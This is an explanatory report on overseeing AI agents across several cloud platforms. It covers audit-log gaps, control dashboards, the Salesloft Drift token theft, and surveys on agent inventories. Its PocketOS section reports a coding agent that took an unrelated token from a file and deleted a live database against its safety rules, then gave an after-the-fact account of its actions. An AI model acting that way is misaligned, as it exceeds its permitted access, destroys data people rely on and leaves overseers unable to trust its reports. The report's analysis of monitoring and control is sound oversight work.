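# Governing AI agents across several clouds: visibility, control dashboards and gaps in oversight

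## How AI agents act in a cloud and what records they leave

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling other systems, with little or no human approval of each step. A program that looks up an order, works out that the shop owes the customer money and sends the payment is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts a refund letter is not. Many companies run agents on platforms such as Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, or business software services like Salesforce. They often use several platforms at once, each with its own accounts, permissions and records. Governing agents across clouds depends largely on what a company can learn about its own agents from those separate records, and what it can then do about it.

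### One tool call, step by step

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation, such as reading a table or sending a payment, and its inputs. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. The customer's code receives the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then writes either another tool call or a final answer. OpenAI and Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describe the same division of labour. One exception that matters for record-keeping is that Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and one request can trigger several searches before the customer's code receives anything back. The response lists what ran, but the customer's systems took no part in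 running it.

Before the operation runs, the service that performs it checks a credential. This is often a token, a short signed text that identifies its holder and expires after a set time. *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives sample records of this check at a gateway, a checkpoint where a company can record, allow or refuse an agent's calls. The samples date from July 2025, when the product was still in preview. In one, the token is invalid and the gateway refuses the request. In another, a caller with a one-hour token issued six seconds earlier successfully uses a tool that lists database tables.

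Both samples are entries in a log, which is one system's dated record of individual events. The entry for the successful call contains the time, the name of the tool and the caller's network address. The arguments and the result both read "REDACTED", and the account field reads "anonymous". Apart from the network address, the only information identifying the caller is a string copied from the token. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* advises customers to keep personal details such as email addresses out of that string. The advice is sensible for privacy, but it means that an investigator also needs the system that issued the token to find out who was calling.

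AWS logs changes to a gateway, such as creating or deleting it, by default. It logs the calls that pass through the gateway only if the customer turns this on and pays extra. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* lists calls to the language model among the events that Amazon records by default. A customer who keeps the default settings will therefore have a record of the agent's calls to its model, but the same log will not include the tool calls that followed.

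Google's defaults are similar. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, records of who read or wrote data are off by default for every service except some parts of BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Administrators who turn the records on can still exempt chosen accounts. Volume and cost probably explain these choices, since a busy system reads data constantly. Logging that is on by default can still miss events. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that some changes to agents left no entry in Microsoft's log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged.

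Coverage is the share of agents, or of their actions, that a log or other record captures. Under default settings, this log has zero coverage of calls through an Amazon gateway.

### A loan application across four platforms

Suppose a bank uses ordinary products to process loans. A loan officer gives an application to an intake agent, which the bank built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. The intake agent reads the documents and passes the case, along with part of its own authority, to a scoring agent on Amazon's cloud. This is called delegation. The scoring agent fetches the applicant's payment history through a gateway from a database on Google's cloud, then writes the score into the customer's record in Salesforce.

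On the first platform, Microsoft records people's exchanges with the intake agent in Purview, its compliance portal. Each entry holds the date, the user and a conversation number, while the text of the conversation is stored separately. Microsoft's audit record also has a field for the resources that an agent opened. The resources Microsoft describes are files in Microsoft 365, its office suite, so the payment history at Google would not be among them.

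The process ends in Salesforce, whose log has a category for requests from Salesforce's own agents. The bank's scoring agent comes from Amazon, so Salesforce would most likely log its request under "external application", the same category as any payroll or mailing software the bank has connected. Salesforce's *Using Event Monitoring* warns that its log files "aren't a system of record" and can lose data during outages.

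| Step | Where a record can sit | What it takes to have it | Who appears as the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer gives the form to the intake agent | Microsoft's Purview audit log | A Microsoft 365 licence for the user; some channels leave no entry | The officer's user ID and the agent's ID |
| The scoring agent consults its model | AWS's log of management events | Nothing, it is on by default | An Amazon user or role |
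| The request for the history passes the gateway | AWS's log of data events | The customer switches it on and pays | A string from a token |
| The database returns the history | Google Cloud's Data Access log | The customer switches it on, except for some BigQuery services | A Google Cloud account |
| The score reaches the customer record | Salesforce's event log files | A paid add-on, for a year's retention | A user name and the name of an application |

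No system in the table records the whole path, and the actor has a different name in every row. The entries are also not linked automatically, because Microsoft assigns IDs to conversations, while Amazon and Salesforce each assign IDs to requests in their own way. Amazon's sample entry comes closest to providing a link, because it has a field for the request IDs of the service behind the gateway, which would let an investigator trace the work one step further.

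The bank needs a trace, which is a set of linked records showing the steps of one task in order across the systems it passed through. To produce one, the systems have to pass along a common identifier, and OpenTelemetry, an open standard, supplies a format for it. Without a common identifier, somebody at the bank has to match entries by time and guess which belong together. Salesforce's hourly files usually arrive three to six hours after an event, and the complete daily file arrives the next day, so nobody can do this matching from the files while the loan is still in progress.

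### The proposal to make agents visible

Researchers saw the need for such records before most of these products existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defined visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. It compared this with how employers supervise staff and shareholders check on managers, because anyone who delegates a task needs a way to find out how it went. The paper assessed three measures for increasing visibility.

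An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output that shows the recipient that an agent is involved, and perhaps which one. It could be a line in the header of a request to another system, or a watermark on an image. Chan and colleagues suggested attaching a card with further details, such as who runs the agent, which tools it can use and what it is supposed to do. A service could then refuse agents that lack certain security guarantees, and a regulator who received complaints about a scam could find the company to contact.

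Real-time monitoring runs automated checks while the agent works and can pause or block an action. It does not have to store anything, which makes it attractive to customers with confidential data. But it can catch only what is recognisable in the moment, such as a payment above a limit. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff over a long period, where bias may become apparent only across many decisions. Detecting that kind of harm requires their third measure, activity logs, kept long enough to be useful. These logs reduce privacy, because a detailed record of what an agent did for a person is close to a record of the person. Partly for this reason, they presented the measures as options for further study and did not call for immediate adoption.

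Much of their analysis relies on the deployer, their term for the company that runs an agent and serves it to users. A deployer can generally see everything the agent puts out, but a tool provider can see only the requests that reach its own service. In the loan process, no platform is in the deployer's position for the whole task. Microsoft hosts one agent and Amazon the other, while Google and Salesforce provide tools. Only the bank has a relationship with all four, and it can see the whole process only if it collects and connects their records itself.

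*Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that agents should, in principle, be easier to follow than people because developers can design them to automatically record their own activity in detail. But it also describes visibility as limited, partly because agents operate at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring cannot match. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), someone investigating an incident would want activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Existing incident reports omit much of this because they rely mostly on public data. To investigate a bad loan decision, the bank would have to gather this material from four vendors.

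All three measures have since become products, at least in part. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a "centralized command center" with identities for agents, gateways that apply policies to their calls, and an audit trail. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent researcher's design for governing AI across a company, lists comparable identity, policy and monitoring products from Amazon and Microsoft. Identifiers arguably changed the most when they became products. Chan and colleagues had in mind a label that outsiders could read, whereas Salesforce's log category for agents covers only Salesforce's own agents.

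### Four abilities under one phrase

Vendors tend to offer these products as "visibility and control", which covers at least four abilities: knowing that an agent exists, knowing what it did, knowing on whose authority it acted, and being able to stop it. A company can have some of these abilities without the others.

Different pieces of software serve them. A registry, which lists agents with their owner, location, tools and status, helps with the first. Logs and traces help with the second. The third depends on credentials that belong to one agent alone and a record of who delegated what to whom. Stopping an agent takes a control plane, the software that sets what agents may do and can change or halt them. It is distinct from the systems in which agents do their work. (AWS uses "control plane operations" more loosely, for a class of log events that includes ordinary calls to a model.) A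 dashboard is the screen on which administrators see what the registry and logs contain. Some dashboards have no stop button, so a company that has bought a dashboard may still be unable to intervene.

*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026), by an engineer at the bank Capital One, separates what an agent is allowed to do from proof of what it did. OpenAI's experience shows that a company can know it has agents without knowing everything they have done. The Reuters report *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) cites two people briefed on the matter as saying that, two months after OpenAI disclosed an accidental hack by its own agents, the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done. OpenAI had built these agents itself, so it presumably had better access to them than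 a bank has to agents on rented platforms.

Amazon's sample entry names the tool but has an anonymous account, so it shows the action without the authority behind it. Authority is harder to trace in the loan process, where the scoring agent was acting for the intake agent, which was acting for the loan officer. The token at the gateway would probably identify the scoring agent, and the entry would then omit the intake agent and the loan officer.

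A company can also know who authorised an agent and still fail to stop what it started. Agents can create further agents to handle parts of a task, and Chan and colleagues pointed out that shutting down the first may leave the others running. They wrote that no methods existed in 2024 for determining when an agent had created another. If every loan application passes through the scoring agent, switching it off also stops the bank's lending, so the person with the authority to do it may hesitate.

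A company can have the last of the four abilities, stopping an agent, without having the second. Asböck (2026), in *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, blocked several agents through Agent 365, Microsoft's control plane for agents, and then searched the audit log. He found some of the blocks, but no activity involving Microsoft's prebuilt agents or agents in SharePoint, its document-sharing service, even when he had blocked them. An administrator could therefore have stopped one of those agents in an emergency and found no entry in that log to prove it. This was one practitioner's test in February 2026, and Microsoft may have changed the behaviour since.

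### Silos between platforms and between departments

A governance silo is a platform or department that governs its own agents under its own rules and keeps its own records, with no shared view. The silos in the loan process are platforms from four vendors, which keep separate logs and use different names for the same actor. Common formats and connections between products can reduce this problem.

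Silos between departments have a different cause and can occur on a single cloud. The lending department may build the intake agent while a risk team builds the scoring agent, and neither tells the other which data its agent uses. Sure describes departments deploying assistants, databases and agents independently until the company no longer consistently knows which systems exist or what data they access. *AGL-1* presents a design and no measurements, so it cannot show how common this is. The description is still plausible, because starting an agent usually takes much less effort than agreeing on who is responsible for it.

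Google's log settings can close a gap in oversight between departments, but not between clouds. An administrator with sufficient authority and a budget for the storage can switch on Data Access logs for a whole organisation. The logs then cover every present and future project, and no department can turn them off in its own. The setting has no effect on Amazon's cloud, where somebody has to find the corresponding setting and pay for it separately.

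## Two incidents: Salesloft Drift and PocketOS

In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, to copy data from hundreds of those companies' Salesforce accounts. In April 2026, a coding agent used a token it had found in a file to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. In both cases the receiving system found the credential valid and carried out the request. Several of the companies involved published accounts detailed enough to work out who could have known or intervened, and when.

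### From a code repository to customers' data

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it by chat, and Drift was connected to the Salesforce account where Cloudflare kept its support records (Cloudflare, 2025). Such connections use OAuth, a standard that lets one service act inside a customer's account at another without knowing the password. The customer approves the connection once, and the service then holds an access token and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attackers stole both kinds.

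According to notices that Salesloft posted during the investigation, collected in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers started outside Salesforce. Between March and June 2025 they had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers store code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are tasks that GitHub runs automatically. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections, which let them log in to customers' systems as Drift.

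Mandiant, an incident-response firm that Google owns, began investigating for Salesloft on 26 or 28 August (the notices differ) and dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March. The thefts from Salesforce began on 8 August, so about four and a half months passed before any customer could have seen something wrong in its logs. In September CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into GitHub or Amazon's cloud, or why it kept the tokens there. Mandiant's final summary, accurate as of 30 September, contains a few of the missing details. The attackers used personal access tokens, which stand in for a developer's password at GitHub, and copied secrets kept in configuration settings.

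*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents the findings of Google's threat intelligence group on thefts that ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported large volumes of data and then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems, including Amazon's cloud and the data warehouse Snowflake. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data.

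Cloudflare's timeline is the most detailed account from a single customer. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account late on 12 August and began reading support cases the next evening. On 14 August they spent hours learning how large the account was and how many requests they could make without attracting attention. They came back after nearly 48 hours and, on 17 August, exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. People sometimes paste credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

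### Separate logs and a late warning

No company could see the whole chain from its own records.

| Company | What its records could show | How it could cut access |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | The intrusion into its GitHub account and Drift's Amazon environment | Revoke Drift's OAuth tokens for all customers, or take Drift offline |
| Salesforce | Logins and queries under Drift's name in its customers' accounts | Disable the connection for every customer |
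| Google | Email accounts that someone opened with Drift's tokens | Revoke those tokens and disable the link to Workspace, its office suite |
| Each customer | Drift's activity in the customer's own accounts, where logging was on | Disconnect Drift from those accounts |

Larsen and colleagues noted that deleting the export jobs did not affect the logs. Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from what remained. Larsen and colleagues advised other customers to search Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs for unusual activity by the Drift user, and to ask Salesforce support for the exact queries the attackers had run. Customers therefore depended on Salesforce for part of the record of what the attackers had taken.

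Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue that day, two days after the last theft in Google's timeline. The customers who published accounts mostly learned of the breach from others. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the export and three days after Salesloft had cut the attackers off. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) reports that the security company disconnected Drift and began investigating once it learned of the breach. Elastic, which makes search software, received no notification, but it investigated after the public reports and found one exposed email account.

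Elastic's email account matters because Salesloft's first notice had told customers without a Salesforce connection that the issue did not affect them. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues corrected this, reporting that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. So for eight days, customers that had connected Drift only to their email had reason to think they were safe. The evidence was probably in Google's logs, which neither Salesloft nor Salesforce could search, an example of a governance silo between platforms.

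Cutting off Drift's access also required several companies to act. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Salesforce later disabled Drift's links to its chat service Slack and its marketing tool Pardot. It then disconnected Salesloft's other products as a precaution, although Salesloft reported no malicious activity in them. Sales teams could keep working, but their records no longer synced between Salesloft and Salesforce. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens, and Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Salesloft asked customers who had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves to revoke those keys in each service.

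### What would have stopped the thefts

Most customers knew they had Drift, and any of them could have disconnected it at any time. SpyCloud may not have known it still had a connection. It was no longer a Salesloft customer but still lost data, which Trend Micro takes as a sign that nobody deactivated its token when the contract ended. A registry listing each connection's owner and status might have prompted someone to remove SpyCloud's. But for current customers, a registry would have shown an approved product with a valid connection.

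They lacked timely knowledge of what Drift's credential was doing and who was using it. The logs listed Drift as the actor because the attackers held Drift's token. The main clue was the network address. Clari/Salesloft told its partners during the clean-up that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses, and that a successful connection from anywhere else was suspect. At Cloudflare, the attackers first read support cases about 21 hours after their first login. Even with the delay in Salesforce's hourly log files, an automatic alert on unfamiliar addresses could have left most of a day to react. That assumes a company collects these logs and has somebody to answer the alert. Cloudflare warned that traffic between two outside services can be difficult to log.

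Okta, which sells identity software, used the same clue to block the connection. It was also a Drift customer, and its *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. The attempts failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved addresses. Okta found them when it searched its logs after hearing of the breach, so the restriction had worked before anyone at the company knew of the attack. Okta has an obvious commercial interest in telling this story, but the comparison with Cloudflare is about as close to a controlled test as such incidents provide, because both companies used the same product, connected it to the same platform and faced the same attackers.

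Few companies had done the same. CyberScoop reported that setting address limits is manual work and needs input from every vendor in the chain, and Okta adds that many software services do not offer the feature. Another option is to bind a token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so that a copy fails on any other machine. This would have helped at Drift only if Salesloft had kept the necessary key somewhere the attackers could not reach. Short-lived credentials alone would have helped less, because the attackers also had refresh tokens.

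Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss but not prevented the break-in. The token at Cloudflare could list every type of record and export the text of all support cases, which seems like more access than a website chat needs. Cloudflare later recommended giving each outside service only the access its job requires.

A gateway run by the customer would not have stopped the attackers, because they called Salesforce directly. The bank in the loan example has the same weakness. If someone copied the scoring agent's Salesforce credential from Amazon's cloud, they could change customer records without passing through the bank's gateway. To prevent this, the bank would have to configure Salesforce to refuse requests that don't come through the gateway, which amounts to Okta's address restriction.

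### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder posted an account of the deletion on X on Saturday 25 April 2026. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion happened the previous afternoon, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also dates it to 24 April.

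The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume that held the live database, in nine seconds by Crane's account.

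He also believed the backups were gone. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes the backups stored with it, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

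Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of finding out. Railway explained how two days later. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps a second set of backups offsite in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre, and the customer had all its data again. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, so Crane's Saturday post accurately described what he could see, but he did not know that Railway still had the offsite copies. Much of the weekend's damage came from this lack of information, since the rental firms were rebuilding records that still existed.

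### What each company could see or refuse

Cursor ran the agent, so it was in a position to inspect the command before it went to Railway. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop tool calls that might destroy live systems, and he says his project also had explicit safety rules. Neither stopped the command. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems an agent calls have to enforce the rules. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no reply from either.

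Anthropic's model wrote the command and could in principle have declined to, but Anthropic did not run it and would not have known from the request alone that the volume held live data. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than the command itself, because a model asked why it acted composes a new answer, which may sound right without describing what happened.

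Railway received a valid token and a properly formed request. Its software treated the request as it would a developer's command or an automated script, Abdelwahab wrote. An agent identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues proposed might have let Railway handle the caller more cautiously. But the agent was using a token PocketOS had made for another purpose, so its request might not have carried an identifier.

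Railway could have delayed the deletion, as it already did for volumes deleted on its dashboard, which users had 48 hours to restore. Deletions requested by software took effect at once. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old endpoint that lacked the delay. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that the 48-hour delay now also applies to requests from software. Tom's Hardware read the company's explanation as an admission of some responsibility.

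Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones exist. A token can cover an entire account, one workspace, one project, or a single environment within a project, and PocketOS's token covered the account. Both seem partly right, because these options limit where a token works but not what it can do there. Only another type, meant for outside applications acting on a user's behalf, limits the actions a token allows. PocketOS could have confined its token to one environment, but apparently had no ordinary token that allowed only domain changes. Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

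PocketOS knew that it had the agent and could read afterwards what the agent had done, but it could not stop the agent, because no administrator can react within nine seconds. Railway could not tell who had authorized the request. The token identified PocketOS's account, and nothing in Railway's description of the incident suggests that Railway could see from the request that no person had asked for a deletion.

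### Whether credentials or visibility failed

Both incidents can be read as ordinary credential failures, of a kind that long predates AI agents and that a shared dashboard would not have stopped. *Empty Pockets*, published on The Daily WTF, a site that collects programming blunders, takes this view of PocketOS and criticizes both the all-powerful token and where the company kept it. The Drift case fits this reading even better, because the thieves were people, the chat agent did nothing unusual, and the same theft would have worked with the tokens of any connected program.

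This reading is largely correct about prevention. A registry entry for Cursor would have shown an approved tool with a known owner. A gateway would have helped only if PocketOS had blocked every other route to Railway, since the agent called Railway directly. If the token had been confined to the staging environment, Railway would have refused the request, whatever the agent decided to do.

"Ordinary" understates the agent's part, though. A script repeats what its author wrote and normally stops with an error if it meets the wrong credential, but this agent searched for another one. Abdelwahab writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. A forgotten token in a file used to be dangerous mainly if an intruder or a careless employee found it, but now an agent working on the same machine can find it and do damage with it during a routine job. This strengthens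 the case for narrow credentials and also means companies cannot rely on past experience to judge which old mistakes are harmless.

Railway's remedies leave some of this risk in place. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a Railway server that issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent connected to that server could still find an old token on the same disk and call Railway directly, as the PocketOS agent did, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he says the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Railway would still accept the old token, although the deletion could now be reversed for 48 hours.

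Visibility matters more after a theft. The attackers wanted the support cases for the credentials inside them, and each credential stayed usable until its owner replaced it. Cloudflare replaced its 104 tokens between 26 and 29 August, nine to twelve days after the export. For six of those days, nobody had told the company that anything was wrong. Better monitoring would probably have shortened this period considerably, even if too late to prevent the export.

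An inventory of credentials and their permissions would have shown PocketOS what the token could do, which a list of agents would not. Crane wrote that the company would never have stored the token had it known. Okta similarly had to know which services connected to its Salesforce account, and from which addresses, before it could restrict access.

The same type of attack soon recurred. From late October 2025, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, attackers compromised Gainsight, another application that many companies connect to Salesforce, and used its tokens against an undisclosed number of those companies. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again lost nothing. Revoking Drift's tokens had ended the earlier campaign but had not affected the tokens held by other applications. To restrict those in advance, a company needs a complete list of its connections and a person responsible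 for each. SpyCloud's leftover token suggests that even a security company may not have such a list.

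## Who owns a company's agents and how many are known

Many companies do not know how many agents they run. Surveys on this give different numbers, partly because respondents disagree about what an agent is. Companies that sell software for finding or governing agents also paid for most of the surveys.

### How many agents companies run

Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* gives an average of 12 agents per organisation. Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation* reports a survey average of 28 among businesses that had deployed any agents. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, found a mean of 36.9 in its survey of 750 technology executives.

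Company size does not explain the differences, because everyone in Salesforce's sample worked at an organisation with at least 1,000 employees, while Gravitee applied its much higher average to firms with as few as 250. Definitions probably matter more. Salesforce defined an agent as software that makes decisions and carries out tasks on its own, with examples ranging from handling a complex support case to scheduling meetings. In its survey, 83% of organisations said that most or all of their teams had adopted agents. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 12 agents unless many respondents counted each product as one agent, even if it was an assistant with 500 users.

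The same problem affected a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, in which 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents. The Alliance acknowledged in a press release, which CIO Influence reprinted, that the answers reflect confusion about what an autonomous agent is.

Gravitee also announced that large American and British firms run three million agents, which is an estimate rather than a count. According to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social, the company started from government estimates of 77,000 American and 8,250 British businesses with at least 250 employees. Multiplying the total by 36.9 agents per company gives about 3.1 million, which is accurate only if the 750 executives' companies are typical of all 85,250. Gravitee's press release says that 47% of agents are unmonitored and unsecured, but the article gives 53%.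 The two figures add up to 100%, so somebody may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares.

Microsoft has better data on a narrower question. Its usage records show active agents at more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies, but they cover only agents built with two Microsoft tools, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder. The number of agents registered in Agent 365 is similarly limited to those that someone has connected to it. In the loan process, Microsoft's records would include the bank's intake agent but not its scoring agent on Amazon's cloud.

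### Gartner's projection of 150,000 agents

The largest figure in circulation comes from the research and advisory company Gartner (2026), which predicted in a press release of 28 April 2026 that the average global Fortune 500 company would have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Vendors have repeated the number. *How to Govern AI Agents Across Multiple Clouds*, a guide from the data-catalogue company Atlan, cites it twice (Winks, 2026), but the only Gartner release in its list of sources is from August 2025. In that release, Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026.

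The April release gives no method, definition of an agent or range of uncertainty. It implies growth of at least ten-thousandfold in three years, or more than twentyfold a year. Salesforce's respondents expected much slower growth, from an average of 12 agents to 20 by 2027, according to CIO Dive.

Both forecasts could be right only if they count different things. Gartner may be including small agents that employees make for themselves, in which case a company with 50,000 staff would need three per person. This fits Gartner's (2026) prediction, made in July 2026, that agents would outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028. The projection is a reasonable warning that a list kept by hand will become unworkable, but it is too poorly documented to base a budget on.

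### Lists and named owners

Surveys also differ widely on how many organisations keep a list of their agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 21% of organisations had a registry that updated in real time. Another 32% had records that did not, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Respondents kept these lists in their own databases (60%), identity systems (42%), internal service catalogues (34%) and third-party agent platforms (17%). These shares total 153%, so some organisations have more than one list, and the lists may not match.

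A later survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) seems more encouraging. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* shows that 53% had an automated central inventory, 18% kept one by hand and 28.2% could see only some of their agents. EMA therefore counted every manual inventory as unreliable. That may be fair for a company with hundreds of agents, but a spreadsheet could be enough for a company with six.

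The rise from 21% with a real-time registry to 53% with an automated inventory might reflect progress between autumn 2025 and summer 2026, or equally might reflect different questions and respondents. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* asked security executives to rate the statement "I know where my agents are". Okta reports that 47% were confident they could identify all their agents, and fewer than 30% agreed strongly. EMA also reports a figure of 47%, but it is the share of companies that lack a reliable list.

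Confidence is also a poor guide to what a company has missed. In Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their view of their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown ones in the past year. At least half must have given both answers. The title overstates the result, because an agent that a company has discovered is no longer unknown to it. A company that searches thoroughly will also report more discoveries than one that never looks.

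Companies seem less likely to have named owners for their agents than to have lists of them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that only 15% of organisations had defined owners for more than three-quarters of their agents. The most common answer, from 34%, was that 26% to 50% of agents had one. Without an owner, nobody has a clear duty to retire an agent when its project ends. EMA's respondents said that 30% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or discontinued, and according to its report, many of these kept their credentials and production access. SpyCloud's leftover Drift token was the same kind of problem.

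Salesforce's respondents also said that half of their agents worked in isolation rather than as part of a multi-agent system. Salesforce, which sells software for connecting agents, presents this as a fault. But isolation in this sense is a weak indicator of how well agents are governed. An agent that works alone can have an owner and complete logs. The bank's intake and scoring agents work together, yet nobody has joined up their records.

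| Survey | Sponsor's relevant product | Respondents | Date | Subject and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Software to connect and govern agents | 1,050 IT leaders in nine countries | Oct–Nov 2025 | Agents in use: average 12; isolated: 50% |
| Jitterbit | Integration and automation software | Over 1,500 IT decision-makers in the US, UK and Brazil | 2026 report | Agents deployed: average 28 |
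| Gravitee | Agent management platform | 750 technology executives | 2026 report | Agents deployed: mean 36.9 |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata | Identity software | 285 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Real-time registry: 21% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Agent security and governance | 445 IT and security staff | Sept and Nov 2025 | Owners for 76–100% of agents: 15% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | Agent discovery and access control | 418 IT and security staff | Jan 2026 | Found unknown agents in the past year: 82% |
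| Okta | Identity software for agents | 306 security executives in six countries | June 2026 | "I know where my agents are": 47% |
| EMA for Cequence | Gateway for agents | 202 IT and security leaders | Published Aug 2026 | No automated central inventory: 47% |

Every sponsor in the table benefits if buyers think they have lost track of their agents. Strata, Zenity and Token Security also helped write the questionnaires, although the Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers in the Zenity and Token Security surveys. A bigger weakness is that all the figures are managers' estimates, and a manager without a complete list cannot know what share of agents is missing from it. The surveys are good evidence that companies often have incomplete lists and agents with no owner, since respondents have little reason to exaggerate their own failings. But they cannot establish how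 many agents exist, and small differences between their results are not meaningful.

### How silos form between departments

Most agents come with software that companies buy. Salesforce's respondents said 36% of their agents came prebuilt from online software services, 34% were embedded in larger business platforms, and their own staff had built the other 30%. A sales manager may get an agent with the customer database, and a service-desk manager another with the ticketing system. Many of these agents are on by default, according to AWS's *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units*.

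Employees add other agents without making a purchase that someone would review. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* describes agents that begin as a plugin, a no-code workflow, a setting in existing software or a quick script. Creating one feels like making a shortcut, so the employee may see no reason to tell the security team.

In a typical large company, each department controls one part of what an agent needs. IT runs the platforms, security issues credentials, a data team decides who may read which tables, and legal staff work out which records the company must keep under laws such as the EU's AI Act. The business unit decides what the agent is for and often pays for it. At the bank, the lending department could change the intake agent's instructions but not the scoring agent's, which belongs to the risk team. Neither team could necessarily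 withdraw access to the payment history on Google's cloud.

This division makes it unclear who answers for a mistake. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* covers a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. The Cloud Security Alliance ran the survey for Aembit, which also sells identity software. When an agent does something unwanted, 28% of organisations hold security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering, and 18% the business or product owner, while 15% were unsure. In Okta's survey, a third of security executives named silos between AI and security teams as a barrier, and 20% said their company leaves each agent to the team that deployed it.

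Companies also use several platforms on purpose. In a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises, 85% used at least two tools for building and coordinating agents (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). These enterprises wanted flexibility and did not fully trust any one vendor's security. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) similarly reports that only 5% of organisations use a single platform. Moving every agent to one vendor is therefore unlikely to be popular.

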